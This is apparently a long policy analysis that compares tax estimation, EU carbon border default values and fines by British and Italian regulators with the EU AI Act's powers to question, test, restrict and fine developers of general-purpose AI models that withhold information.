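The officers' error in Evesham grew from 19% to 58% because they billed Rahman for the difference between two large numbers. Let P be a restaurant's purchases, w the share it wastes, m its mark-up, D the sales it declared and t the rate of VAT. The extra tax is

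t × [P(1 − w)(1 + m) − D].

An imaginary restaurant buys £60,000 of ingredients a year and declares sales of £140,000 before VAT, which is charged at 20%. A tax officer works out a mark-up of 200% from the menu, so he expects sales of £180,000 and bills the owner for the £8,000 of VAT on the difference. The owner then produces kitchen records showing that 10% of the food was thrown away.

| Mark-up | Wastage | Estimated sales | Extra VAT |
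|---|---|---|---|
| 200% | none | £180,000 | £8,000 |
| 200% | 10% | £162,000 | £4,400 |
| 180% | 10% | £151,200 | £2,240 |
| 150% | 10% | £135,000 | none |

If the owner proves 10% wastage, the bill falls by 45%. If the officer also overlooked a lunchtime discount that lowers the true mark-up to 180%, the remaining bill halves. At a mark-up of 150%, the owner has declared more than the estimate and owes nothing. With wastage at 10% and a mark-up of 200%, each 1% error in estimated sales changes the bill by about 7.4%. The same error would change the bill by only 1% for an owner who declared nothing. The method is therefore less accurate the larger the share of sales the owner declared.

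Officials can also repeat an error across several years. Tax Adviser's *Investigating underpaid VAT* describes an officer who works out a tobacconist's mark-up from one representative period and uses it to assess the last four years. If the restaurant's officer did the same, ignoring the wastage would cost the owner £14,400. According to the magazine, officers usually discuss their figures with the business before issuing an assessment, so the business can point out staff discounts or stock it threw away.

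But an owner who points out the wastage is unlikely to mention that the officer also missed a profitable catering contract. Almost all the corrections owners offer will lower the estimate, so one that starts out unbiased will tend to end up too low. An overseer of AI should expect the same from developers. It should also be wary of inferring a developer's undeclared training runs by subtracting the declared ones from the developer's total computing, because a small error in the total could hide an entire run or suggest one that never happened.

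### Showing the taxpayer the estimate

India's Income-tax Act 2025 replaced the Act of 1961 in April 2026. Wadhwa (2026), in slides for an accountants' seminar, describes the old section 144, on best-judgment assessment, as substantially retained in the new section 271. According to the Income Tax Department's *Best judgment assessment* (2026), an officer must make such an assessment when someone fails to file a return or comply with certain notices; the British authority, by contrast, has discretion. The Indian officer must consider all the relevant material he has gathered and give the taxpayer an opportunity to be heard. Before assessing, he normally serves a notice that sets a date and time for the taxpayer to show why the assessment should not go ahead.

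The officer can skip this notice if he has already sent one under section 268(1), which officials use to request returns, accounts and other information, presumably because the earlier notice counts as a warning. But the taxpayer can't learn from a request for documents what the officer will assume if he doesn't supply them, so he can't judge how much withholding them will cost him.

In Evesham the officer sent Rahman's accountants her whole calculation and invited comments. They replied three months later, after she had issued the assessment, and their four objections did not include the double counting. She was still right to send the calculation, because only someone who can see the workings can find a mistake in them. Finding one also takes time. Taxmann's *Assessment Without Personal Hearing Invalid*, a 2026 opinion piece, complains that officials in India often send a single consolidated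 notice a few days before their own deadline and demand an immediate answer.

### Following up the taxpayer's explanation

American investigators can apply the same reasoning to everything a person owns. Under the *net-worth method*, they calculate the increase in the taxpayer's assets over a year, then add living costs and other nondeductible expenses. If the total is well above the reported income, they claim the excess as unreported income.

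In *Holland v. United States* (1954), a married couple had reported about $31,000 over three years while their net worth rose by about $113,000. They said they had started with $113,000 in cash, mostly in $100 bills, which they kept at various times in a canvas bag, a suitcase and a metal box. The government had no direct evidence against this claim, but it pointed out that the couple had earlier lost their furniture over an unpaid balance of $92.20 and had lived apart for about eight years to save money. A jury convicted them of evading tax for one of the years.

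The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction but thought the method dangerous. The extra wealth might be a gift, a loan or an inheritance, and an honest person may be unable to recount his financial history. The judges also worried about charts in the jury room, because "bare figures have a way of acquiring an existence of their own". They therefore expected the government to follow up the taxpayer's *leads*, meaning explanations that it could reasonably check and that would clear him if true. If prosecutors can't show they did this, the trial judge may treat the leads as true and find the case too weak to go to the jury.

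Agents had not checked the Hollands' story that some of the cash came from selling two cafés in the 1920s and exchanging gold in 1933. The court excused this because the rest of the evidence showed that any money the couple had in 1933 was gone by 1946. The government also had to identify a likely source of taxable income. It identified the couple's hotel, where reported profits had dropped to about a quarter of the previous owner's although business seemed to be growing. In *United States v. Massei* (1958), the court added that prosecutors don't have to identify a likely source if they rule out every non-taxable source.

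*Holland* requires more investigation than *Van Boeckel* does, largely because the Hollands faced prison. In an American civil tax claim, courts presume the tax authority's figure is valid until the taxpayer rebuts it, while prosecutors must prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt. An AI overseer could likewise investigate more thoroughly when the consequences for the developer are more serious. Rough evidence may be enough to decide which developer to inspect. But if the overseer is about to fine a developer for hiding a training run, and the developer says the computing went to a named customer, the overseer should check that customer's contract before imposing the fine.

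### Values published in advance

The European Union's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism charges importers for the greenhouse gases that producers emit in making goods such as steel, cement and fertiliser. Under *Regulation (EU) 2023/956 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), an importer surrenders certificates, each covering one tonne of carbon dioxide or its equivalent. The importer can declare *actual emissions*, calculated from the plant's own data. Otherwise it can use a *default value*, which the European Commission derives from secondary data and publishes for each product and country, so the charge can be set without an investigation.

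Europalov's *EUs karbongrensejusteringsmekanisme* (2025), a Norwegian page that reproduces the preamble to the rules, gives the Commission's reasoning. Importers of unusually dirty goods would gain from a default set at the national average, so the Commission adds a *mark-up* that increases the assumed emissions. It bases the mark-up on how far plants inside the EU deviate from the EU average, because it cannot easily verify data from plants elsewhere. For steel, the mark-up is 10% in 2026, 20% in 2027 and 30% from 2028. The Commission phased it in to give companies time to adapt and because there might be too few accredited verifiers at first.

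A company might also claim not to know where its materials came from. If it cannot identify the country that produced a *precursor* (a material that goes into the finished product), the Commission applies the default for the country with the highest emissions for that precursor, so the company never does better by claiming ignorance than by answering honestly.

Fertiliser importers face a mark-up of only 1%. S&P Global quotes a commissioner, Stéphane Séjourné, as saying the purpose was to avoid price increases. Fertilizers Europe (2025), which represents European producers, complained that the low figure would significantly weaken the mechanism. Its members compete with the imports, so it is not neutral, but the complaint has merit. If a plant's emissions are 15% above its country's average, a 1% mark-up gives its customers no reason to declare them.

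Even a 10% mark-up may be too low once the rest of the formula comes in. Shanghai Metals Market's *SMM Launches Stainless Steel CBAM Calculator* works through the figures for a common grade of cold-rolled stainless steel. China's default is 5.59 tonnes of emissions per tonne of steel. Importers also get a deduction that reflects the free allowances EU producers still receive, and it is much larger for those who use the default. In 2026 an importer using the default needs

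5.59 × 1.10 − 1.24 = 4.91 certificates per tonne.

Suppose the mill emits 5.3 tonnes, about 5% less than the default. On the same benchmarks, declaring this would require about 5.19 certificates, so the importer does better by withholding the figure, even though the mill is cleaner than the Commission assumes. At the 2027 mark-up of 20%, Shanghai Metals Market puts the break-even point at 5.61 tonnes, so the importer would then save by declaring.

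A rule on foreign carbon prices may lead more importers to use real data. According to SteelOrbis' *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*, importers who use default emissions can deduct only the Commission's standard carbon price for the country of production, even if the producer paid more.

The Commission also made mistakes in the tables. According to its correction of July 2026, reproduced in Europalov's *EUs karbongrensejusteringsmekanisme* (2026), officials made transcription errors while assembling the tables in a hurry. For a few products from countries including Albania and Gabon, they had left out the national default, so importers had to use a general one that was as high or higher. The correction applies retroactively, which is welcome for those importers. But it also retroactively raised the general default for some stainless steel from 4.94 to 5.02,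 according to Shanghai Metals Market, though importers who had relied on the published figure could not have known it was wrong.

### Which is fairer, and which draws out more

A default is fairer when many parties lack data through no fault of their own, because no official has to decide whom to suspect. But it can be a poor fit for any one company, so its fairness depends on whether companies can easily replace it with real data. The EU did not fully provide for this at the start, since verifiers cannot issue their first reports until January 2027. A best-judgment assessment fits the individual better, but it relies on whatever an officer could find in a few hours.

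Defaults probably draw out more information, because they give companies a reason to report before anyone investigates. Suppose five mills emit 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 tonnes per tonne of steel, ignoring deductions and the cost of verification. With a default of 6, the two cleanest mills report. The other three average 8, so the regulator raises the default to 8 and the third mill reports too. If the regulator keeps raising the default this way, eventually only the dirtiest mill doesn't report, as with the apple boxes in Grossman's example. A fixed mark-up stops this process early. Even a 30% mark-up raises a default of 6 only to 7.8, so the mills emitting 8 and 10 tonnes still don't report. The Commission must revise its values by December 2027, and it could use the reports it has received by then to estimate the emissions of the plants that haven't reported.

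The disadvantage of publishing a default figure is that a company can calculate exactly when it would save money by not reporting its own. Shanghai Metals Market now offers a calculator for this. A restaurant owner can't make that comparison until his tax assessment arrives, but then he too will correct an estimate that is too high and pay one that is too low without mentioning the error.

Britain will face the same difficulty when its carbon levy begins in January 2027. SteelOrbis' *UK publishes illustrative CBAM rate and default emissions values* (2026) reports the government's principle that default values should give no advantage over real data. Yet for the first two years the government will use one default value per steel product, with a 10% mark-up, for every country of origin. Importers who buy from the mills with the highest emissions will therefore still gain by using the default.

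An AI regulator could presume that any large developer that doesn't report its training compute is above the legal limit. The regulator wouldn't have to invent a number, and a developer below the limit could rebut the presumption by showing its records.

### Mistakes that money can put right

Courts tolerate rough estimates in tax because the authority can correct them. Rahman's case, about a restaurant's drinks bill, took nearly eight years to get from the assessment to the Court of Appeal, but a lower figure eventually replaced the wrong one. If an estimate is too low, the authority can issue a further assessment when new evidence emerges, within a time limit. Until then, the public has lost some revenue.

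An AI overseer can refund a fee or a fine in the same way. It cannot give a developer back the months in which a mistaken hold kept its model off the market, and competitors may have released something better by the time an appeal succeeds. Underestimating a model's danger is worse than overestimating it. A developer will appeal against an estimate that is too high, as taxpayers do, but it has no reason to appeal against one that is too low. If the developer has meanwhile published the model's weights, the overseer cannot recall the copies by correcting its estimate later. Rough estimates therefore suit decisions that the overseer can reverse, such as requiring more tests or a short delay. The overseer should insist on the developer's actual results before it clears a model for a release that nobody can undo.

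## A fine in Britain and a block in Italy: two answers to a missing reply

An overseer that insists on a developer's actual results needs a way to get them. British regulators can fine a company for failing to answer, whether or not it has done anything else wrong. The Italian data protection authority used a faster method in January 2025. It sent questions to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, and two days later ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data.

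### Seven attempts to reach a car park company

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces British consumer law. Until 2025 it could fine a company at most £30,000 for not complying with an investigation. It can now impose a fixed fine of up to £30,000 or 1% of annual turnover, whichever is higher, plus up to £15,000 or 5% of daily turnover, whichever is higher, for each day the company doesn't reply. It first used the new power to fine Euro Car Parks, one of Britain's largest private parking operators.

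According to the CMA's *Final enforcement notice to Euro Car Parks Limited*, the CMA tried seven times to get a response from the company. On 25 July 2025 it sent an information request by tracked post, and a member of staff took another copy to the company's registered office. The answers were due on 4 September. The CMA emailed reminders in August and heard nothing. The day after the deadline, it delivered a letter that asked for an explanation and gave the company another week. An employee at the office confirmed that colleagues had passed the original request to the director named on it, but the company still didn't reply.

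On 20 October the CMA sent the company a provisional notice that gave its reasons for proposing a fine and invited a response. The company responded in writing on 5 November and in person a week later. It said that some of its officers had mistaken an email of 4 August for a scam and blocked the CMA's addresses. They had been suspicious of an exclamation mark, a request for a director's email address and the sign-off "many thanks". The director had been abroad when the request arrived.

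The CMA did not consider this a reasonable excuse. Its emails came from government addresses, fraudsters rarely deliver letters by hand, and the request didn't ask for money. Nobody at the company had phoned the CMA to check whether the request was genuine. When the provisional notice arrived, one of the company's officers immediately checked that it was genuine, partly because it contained the word "enforcement".

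The CMA based the fine on the parent company's turnover of £63.1 million, which gave a limit of £630,934. It put the breach in its most serious category, charged 75% of the limit and rounded the result to £473,000. It dropped a proposed daily penalty because the company started answering after the provisional notice and finished on 4 December. Thirty days at £15,000 a day would have added £450,000, which the company avoided by answering late rather than never. Rewarding a late answer seems right, because a company has no reason to hurry if it will pay the same whatever it does next.

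The CMA imposed the fine on 10 December without opening an investigation or finding that Euro Car Parks had broken consumer law. It only had to show that it had made a valid request and that the company had missed the deadline without a reasonable excuse. It therefore didn't have to assume anything about what the missing documents contained, unlike American trade officials when they choose an adverse rate.

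The public may still draw its own adverse inference, which is presumably why Euro Car Parks asked the High Court to stop the CMA naming it. Mrs Justice Eady heard the application on 11 February, and the court refused it (*Euro Car Parks Limited v Competition & Markets Authority*, 2026). The company also appealed against the fine. According to the CMA's *Euro Car Parks Ltd fixed penalty* (2026), it does not have to pay until the appeal ends, unless the court orders otherwise.

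The appeal was still going on in July 2026, when the CMA opened a consumer law investigation. Lewis Silkin's *No Parking* (2026) says the investigation concerns the company's practices at petrol stations and its handling of customers' appeals. By then almost a year had passed since the first request, though the company's silence accounted for only about three months of that.

### Answers that turn out to be wrong

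Ofcom, the British communications regulator, also fines companies that answer inaccurately. In July 2024 and June 2025 it sent Meta formal questions about WhatsApp Business for a review of the market for business text messages. Meta gave inaccurate answers to five of them, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into Meta's compliance with statutory requests for information* (2026). Some of the errors went uncorrected for up to 11 months, according to a Reuters report by Bahceli. On 9 November 2026, Ofcom fined Meta £450,000, reduced by 25% from £600,000 because Meta admitted liability and settled.

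Ofcom has imposed larger fines on other companies. It fined TikTok £1.875 million for providing inaccurate data about parents' use of a feature for supervising their children's accounts (SCL, *Ofcom fines TikTok £1.875 million for providing inaccurate data on safety controls*, 2024). It fined Fenix, the provider of OnlyFans, £1.05 million (SCL, *Ofcom fines provider of OnlyFans £1.05 million*). Fenix took over 16 months to discover its mistake, and Ofcom opened its investigation after Fenix disclosed the mistake.

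Fining a company that reports its own error can discourage others from reporting theirs. Suppose a company finds a mistake that Ofcom has a 20% chance of discovering, and the fine would be £1 million. Keeping quiet costs the company £200,000 on average, so reporting the mistake saves money only if it reduces the fine by more than 80%. AI developers will often find errors in old test results, and an overseer that wants to hear about them should impose only a very small fine when a developer promptly reports a correction.

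### A challenge to the questions themselves

On 10 February 2026 Ofcom used another power, under the Online Safety Act 2023, to demand content moderation data from Meta, TikTok and X. It asked how much material they removed or restricted, how quickly, how many users had already seen it, and how appeals turned out. The companies asked the High Court to quash the requests. The Indian Express' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against UK watchdog* reports that X called Ofcom's request the most burdensome it had received from any regulator and said complying would cost millions of pounds. On 30 October, in the first court test of this power, two judges rejected the challenge in full.

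The companies argued that Ofcom was evading the limits on the Act's separate system of transparency reports, which cover less information and could not start until June 2026. Administrative Court Blog's *Information notices under the Online Safety Act* (2026) explains that the judges agreed an authority may not use a general power to get around the safeguards on a specific one. But transparency reports are for publication, whereas Ofcom wanted this data for its own use and might not be allowed to publish it. An AI overseer could make the same distinction between publishing information and using it internally when a developer objects that its test results are too sensitive to release.

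TikTok also complained that Ofcom had wanted a database of this kind since late 2024 and was "working in reverse" to justify it. The judges accepted that Ofcom may have wanted the information from the start. They saw nothing unlawful in that as long as Ofcom kept an open mind, and Ofcom had consulted the companies before sending the final requests.

Ofcom also didn't need to have a specific task in mind before asking for information, according to Rebel News' *Ofcom need not name a 'specific task' to demand platform data*. This would matter a great deal to an AI overseer, which often can't know how it will use test results until it has read them.

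The companies' best argument was about cost, because the Act requires each request to be proportionate. The judges decided for themselves whether the request was proportionate, but on Ofcom's need for the information they asked only whether its view was rational. Legal 500's *When Ofcom Asks For Your Data, Saying No Just Got Harder* (2026) reports that the companies lost because they pointed to heavy compliance costs without showing how much the request added to what the Act already made them spend. The judges left open whether a long series of requests could together be disproportionate, and a developer that faces several overseers is likely to raise this.

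Legal 500 also points out that a company can't avoid a question by saying it never collected the figures, because Ofcom can make it produce them. Ofcom can also order certain providers to let an official remotely watch their systems run and see the results of required tests. A similar power would let an AI overseer require a test that a developer had never run. The process may still be slow, since some deadlines in Ofcom's requests run to March 2027, over a year after it sent them, and an AI developer might well have replaced the model by then.

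### When withholding is worth the fine

The CMA could easily tell that it had received no reply, but an authority needs another source of evidence to detect an incomplete one. In two cases from 2025, described in a review of competition enforcement on Mondaq, that evidence emerged after *dawn raids*, unannounced inspections of a company's premises.

During an investigation of synthetic turf makers, the European Commission compared a reply from one of them, Eurofield, with documents it had collected in its raids and found the reply incomplete. It fined Eurofield and its former parent 0.3% of their combined turnover, then reduced the fine by 30% for cooperation, to about $194,000.

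Ryanair told the Italian competition authority that it prepared no business plans for Italy and made its strategic decisions informally, without documenting them. The authority found that Ryanair did have business plans and fined it $1.47 million. Ryanair said it would appeal. A developer that says it never tested for a certain danger is making much the same kind of claim, and an overseer that can't search the developer's offices or servers has little evidence to check it against.

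A fine deters a company from withholding only if

p × F > G,

where p is the chance that the authority discovers the withholding and punishes it, F is the fine, and G is what the company gains by withholding.

When a company ignores a request, p is close to 1. A small firm with a turnover of £60 million might hold records that, if the CMA saw them, would force it to refund £2 million to customers. The CMA can impose a fixed fine of at most £600,000, which is too little on its own to make the firm answer. But it can also charge a daily penalty of up to £15,000, and with both at their maximum, the total exceeds £2 million after 94 days.

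Under the same limits, an AI developer with a turnover of £30 billion could face a fixed fine of up to £300 million and a daily penalty of up to about £4.1 million. Suppose it has released a new model that earns it an extra £10 million in profit a day, and it expects to have to withdraw the model once the overseer sees its test results. Because that profit exceeds the daily penalty, the maximum fines outweigh the developer's total profit from the model only for the first 50 days. After that, the longer it stalls, the better off it is. The overseer would need a daily penalty larger than the daily profit, or the power to suspend sales until the developer answers.

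If a company sends a misleading answer, p may be far below 1. Suppose each company sends one, the authority has a 20% chance of finding out, and the developer would gain 90 days of extra profit. The Online Safety Act caps fines at £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, which is much higher than the CMA's limit.

| | Small firm | Large AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from withholding | £2 million | £900 million |
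| Expected fine under the CMA's 1% limit | £120,000 | £60 million |
| Expected fine under the Online Safety Act's limit | £3.6 million | £600 million |
| Chance of detection needed under the Online Safety Act's limit | 11% | 30% |

The fixed fine under the CMA's limit would be too small to deter either company, even if the authority were certain to find out. The higher limit would easily deter the small firm, but it would deter the developer only if the chance of detection were above 30%.

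If a company that gets caught also loses what it gained, the condition becomes p × (F + G) > G. The small firm would still have to refund its customers once the records came out, so under the CMA's limit a 77% chance of detection would be enough. A developer that has already sold its model for three months keeps both the profit and the lead over its competitors, unless the overseer can take them away.

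Regulators also tend to fine well below the maximum. Ofcom fined AVS Group, which runs 18 adult websites, £1 million for lacking robust age checks and only £50,000 for not answering its questions, according to Inforrm's *Law and media round up 8 December 2025* (2025). If not answering had hidden the missing age checks, the company would have paid £950,000 less. An AI developer's internal test results are much easier to hide than missing age checks, which anyone can notice by visiting the website.

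An overseer can discourage withholding by making detection more likely, for example through inspections or protection for whistleblowers. It can also hold individuals liable. Ofcom can require a company to name a senior manager, who is criminally liable if the company commits an information offence that the manager failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent. A developer may treat even a very large fine as a business expense, but its managers are unlikely to see a criminal conviction that way.

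### Two days in January

The Italian data protection authority, the Garante, enforces EU privacy law. In late January 2025 the consumer organisation Altroconsumo complained to it about DeepSeek's chatbot, which millions of people worldwide had downloaded within days. On 28 January the Garante wrote to the two Chinese companies that provide the service. According to Garante privacy's *IA* (2025), its press release that day, it asked what personal data they collected, from what sources, for what purposes and on what legal basis, and whether they kept it on servers in China. The companies had 20 days to answer, according to Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing*.

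The companies replied on 30 January. According to Garante privacy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), they said that they did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to them. The Garante judged this wholly insufficient. The same day, it restricted the companies' processing of Italian users' data in its *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* and opened an inquiry.

The companies still had 18 days to answer, but waiting would probably have achieved little. They had denied that the Garante had any right to ask, and they hadn't requested more time or offered to send the rest later. The Garante also didn't need to prove that they were misusing anyone's data, because EU privacy law requires a company to show that it has a legal basis for processing and, in effect, the company loses by default if it doesn't.

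The Garante's order created a legal duty to stop processing data, which somebody still had to obey or enforce. The English headline of the Garante's announcement says that it "blocks" DeepSeek, but events later that year suggest that DeepSeek kept its Italian users.

On 16 December 2025 the Italian competition authority, which had fined Ryanair, closed a separate case against DeepSeek. The authority had objected that DeepSeek didn't properly warn users about *hallucinations*, false statements that a model presents as fact. According to a case note on Mondaq, DeepSeek had shown only a general notice that its answers were "for reference only", with no Italian translation. To end the case, DeepSeek promised to put a permanent warning in Italian below the box where users type, add another to conversations about law, medicine or money, and translate its terms and conditions. It also promised technical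 work to reduce hallucinations. It had 90 days to do all this.

These promises would make little sense if Italians could no longer use the chatbot, so the service was apparently still available to them more than ten months after the Garante's order. It is unclear how much DeepSeek changed what it does with their data.

DeepSeek had denied operating in Italy, yet it was now offering to write warnings in Italian, perhaps because the competition authority was asking for much less than the Garante had. A banner costs almost nothing, whereas a full answer to the Garante might have exposed everything DeepSeek did with personal data. The competition authority also depended less on DeepSeek for its evidence, since anyone could open the chatbot and see that the warning was inadequate. It can check just as easily whether the banners have appeared, but it will find it much harder to check whether DeepSeek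 has filtered its training data as promised.

The Garante could use these promises, which are good evidence that DeepSeek serves people in Italy. Italy's communications authority has also reserved the right to act against the company. When several overseers deal with one developer, they should compare the answers it gives them.

### Which response suits an AI developer

The Garante imposed its block two days after asking its questions. The CMA took 138 days to fine Euro Car Parks, which eventually answered everything.

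The CMA was slower partly because it gave the company a proper hearing. Euro Car Parks had 16 days between the provisional notice and its written response, and it knew the size of the proposed fine. DeepSeek's reply and the Garante's order came on the same day, which left no time for a hearing on the restriction itself. Acting without that hearing was easier to defend because the companies had rejected EU law outright. It would be much harder to defend if a developer had sent half the documents and asked for another week. In that case, an overseer could impose a restriction for two weeks, hear the developer during that time, and let the restriction lapse unless it found good reason to extend it.

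A mistaken fine does less lasting harm than a mistaken restriction. Euro Car Parks doesn't have to pay until its appeal is over, and it will owe nothing if it wins, although the court can't undo the publicity. A developer under a restriction loses customers from the first day, and it won't get them all back if it wins. But waiting can also do permanent harm. If the Garante had spent five months on a fine, DeepSeek could have gone on collecting Italians' data, and no later decision could guarantee that every copy was gone. The choice should depend on which mistake would be harder to correct. A fine is plainly right for a parking company's missing paperwork, but a developer that won't say whether its new model can help someone make a biological weapon is a strong candidate for a restriction.

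Both methods depend on what the company has to lose in the country. CMA staff could go to Euro Car Parks' office, and the CMA can recover an unpaid fine through the British courts. Meta, TikTok and X are foreign-owned, but they fought Ofcom in a London court rather than ignore it, presumably because they want to keep doing business in Britain. When the American message board 4chan ignored Ofcom's requests, Ofcom fined it £20,000 plus £100 a day for up to 60 days. Even a far larger fine would be hard to collect from a company with no staff or property in the country.

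An overseer may have more success with the businesses that a foreign developer relies on, because many of them have local offices and assets. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can send information requests to hosting companies, suppliers and commercial partners if it believes they have what it needs. With the right powers, an overseer could also order app stores to remove a product or payment companies to stop handling its subscriptions.

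None of this affects the copies that people have already downloaded of the model, which DeepSeek has published for others to use. Someone in Milan who runs it on their own computer sends no data to China, so the Garante has less reason to worry than an overseer that thinks the model itself is dangerous.

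## The EU AI Act: from information request to fine

The EU AI Act gives one authority, the European Commission, powers that Britain and Italy divide among several. Acting through its AI Office, the Commission can question the provider of a general-purpose AI model, test the model, demand changes to it, keep it off the European market and fine the provider. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). By early December the Commission had sent several rounds of questions but had announced no stronger action.

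The providers' own duties began a year earlier. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts with AI Lab Security Requests* explains that since August 2025, Article 53 has required every provider to keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with *systemic risk*, the Act's term for the large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. These providers must assess and reduce that risk, evaluate the models, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their infrastructure from cyberattack.

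The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) gives providers until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. If the provider of such a model can't produce a document, it may not have had to write one yet. The Commission should check the model's release date before it draws conclusions from the missing document.

### Asking the provider

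The European Commission can begin informally. It describes technical compliance dialogues, in which the AI Office discusses safety practices with a provider, as "a first tool of choice". A provider will probably speak more freely about an unfinished test in such a dialogue, but it can also use the dialogues to put off a difficult answer for months.

Article 91 lets the Commission send a formal information request even if it has no evidence of a breach. A legal briefing on Mondaq explains that each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. A provider may ask for an extension if it does so before the deadline and gives reasons. The Commission then considers whether the extra time would harm its investigation. These rules are a sensible way to deal with a developer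 that repeatedly asks for extensions.

It is less clear whether a provider may ignore a request. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the first letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under EU competition law, a company may leave a simple request unanswered, and the Commission can fine it only for a misleading answer. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, treats simple requests the same way when they concern certain *AI systems*, meaning products such as chatbots that developers build on their own models. When the AI Office sends a simple request about one of these systems, it must tell the company that it need not reply.

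The amendments did not change Article 91, and Mondaq reads the Act as allowing a fine for ignoring a request about a model. That seems right. But a company that ignored a letter headed "simple request" could plausibly argue that the Commission had misled it about its duty. The Commission could remove the doubt by stating in the letter that a reply is compulsory.

### Testing the model itself

Article 92, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, lets the Commission evaluate a model when the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient to assess whether the provider is complying. The AI Office must first consult a board of national representatives. It may also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel, even if the provider has answered every question.

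An evasive reply gives the Commission a legal ground for examining the model. In one respect, this is better than drawing an adverse inference, because the Commission can measure what the provider left out instead of assuming it. The prospect of an examination also gives providers a reason to answer the first information request properly.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, sets out how much access to a model the European Commission can demand. At the least intrusive level, evaluators send the model prompts through an *API*, an interface that lets other software use it. They may also read the source code, work on the infrastructure that hosts the model, or inspect and change the system's state while it runs. They may even get the *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, which would let them run their own copy. The Commission can ask for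 every level of access that the provider gives its employees, and can ask for more.

The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission could hardly demand the weights to check a copyright policy. Its decision must specify the technical means and the deadline, and may set a minimum speed. Without one, a provider could grant access that is too slow for practical testing. An evaluation that needs 200,000 answers takes a little over three hours at 1,000 answers a minute, but nearly two weeks at ten a minute. The provider must also remove any constraint that would materially impede the evaluation.

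The Commission may require the provider to disable logs of what the evaluators do, as far as needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A provider that could read the evaluators' prompts might train the model to pass those particular tests. But without these logs, the provider has no record of its own to use in disputing a bad result. The Commission should therefore keep a complete record and let the provider's outside experts examine it before making any decision that relies on the evaluation.

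The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing, choosing them through a public call or directly from the scientific panel. When it assesses their independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with this provider or another over at least the previous 12 months. None of these factors automatically disqualifies an expert. A strict ban on such ties would be hard to apply, because the people who know how to test the most capable models have often done so for the companies that build them.

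A provider may object to an expert, but the objection can end the appointment only if the provider "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the criteria. Even then, the Commission decides whether to end it. This stops a provider from delaying an evaluation by challenging one expert after another, but it gives less protection to a provider that reasonably suspects an expert fails the criteria and can't prove it.

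These powers are useful only if the Commission has the staff and equipment to exercise them. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain that found the AI Office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. An evaluation can show what a model does now, but the Commission still needs documents and witnesses to find out what the provider knew at release.

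### Changing, restricting or recalling the model

Under Article 93, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, the Commission may request measures from a provider "where necessary and appropriate". It may ask the provider to comply with Article 53, or with Article 54, which requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there. If an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission may ask the provider to reduce that risk. It may also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores any of these requests risks a fine.

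The Commission can demand that a provider reduce a model's risk only after an evaluation, so a provider has some reason to block the evaluation by refusing access. The Commission could still restrict the model, because Article 93 doesn't require an evaluation for that. But a restriction is much harsher, and the Commission would have to defend it in court with less evidence, so it might hesitate where it would readily have asked for a better safeguard. The legislature could fix this by letting the Commission demand temporary safeguards whenever a provider blocks an evaluation.

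Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider. According to the text of Article 93 published by DATUREX, a German data protection consultancy, the provider of a model with systemic risk can use the dialogue to offer commitments to reduce the risk. The Commission may then make them binding and declare no further grounds for action. DeepSeek ended its Italian consumer case in a similar way. A provider that knows more about its model than the Commission does can offer the least demanding commitment that sounds adequate.

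The implementing regulation reduces this problem for cases that could lead to a fine. The Commission can reopen closed proceedings if the provider breaks its commitments, the measures don't work, or the decision to close rested on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. A provider that gets a case closed by withholding information therefore can't be sure it will stay closed.

Before opening proceedings, the Commission can order *interim measures*, including keeping a model off the market. It must show that the case is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It also needs a *prima facie* finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence so far points to one.

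This is the closest the EU rules come to the order the Garante made against DeepSeek two days after first questioning the company. A provider's failure to answer might count as the infringement, since the Act obliges it to answer. But silence alone would hardly show a risk of serious damage, so the Commission would need other evidence, such as a whistleblower's report or an attack on another company's servers.

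The implementing regulation sets no maximum length for an interim measure and doesn't guarantee a hearing beforehand. Article 94 of the Act partly makes up for this by giving providers the procedural rights in the EU's general rules on product safety checks. Those rules require an authority that acts urgently without hearing a company to hear it as soon as possible afterwards and review the measure promptly. The Commission would still do well to put an expiry date in each order.

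### Fines and the provider's defence

Article 101 allows a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. To impose a fine, the Commission must show that the provider intentionally or negligently breached its main duties, ignored an information request, gave an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, or refused access to the model. The limit is the same in every case, so withholding information can in theory cost a provider as much as the breach it conceals. British consumer law, by contrast, sets a lower limit for ignoring a request than for breaking the underlying rules.

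The Act's main weakness in dealing with delay is that Article 101 doesn't provide for a daily penalty. A developer with a turnover of €30 billion would owe at most €900 million. If its extra profit were €10 million a day, as in the British example, it would recover the fine in 90 days.

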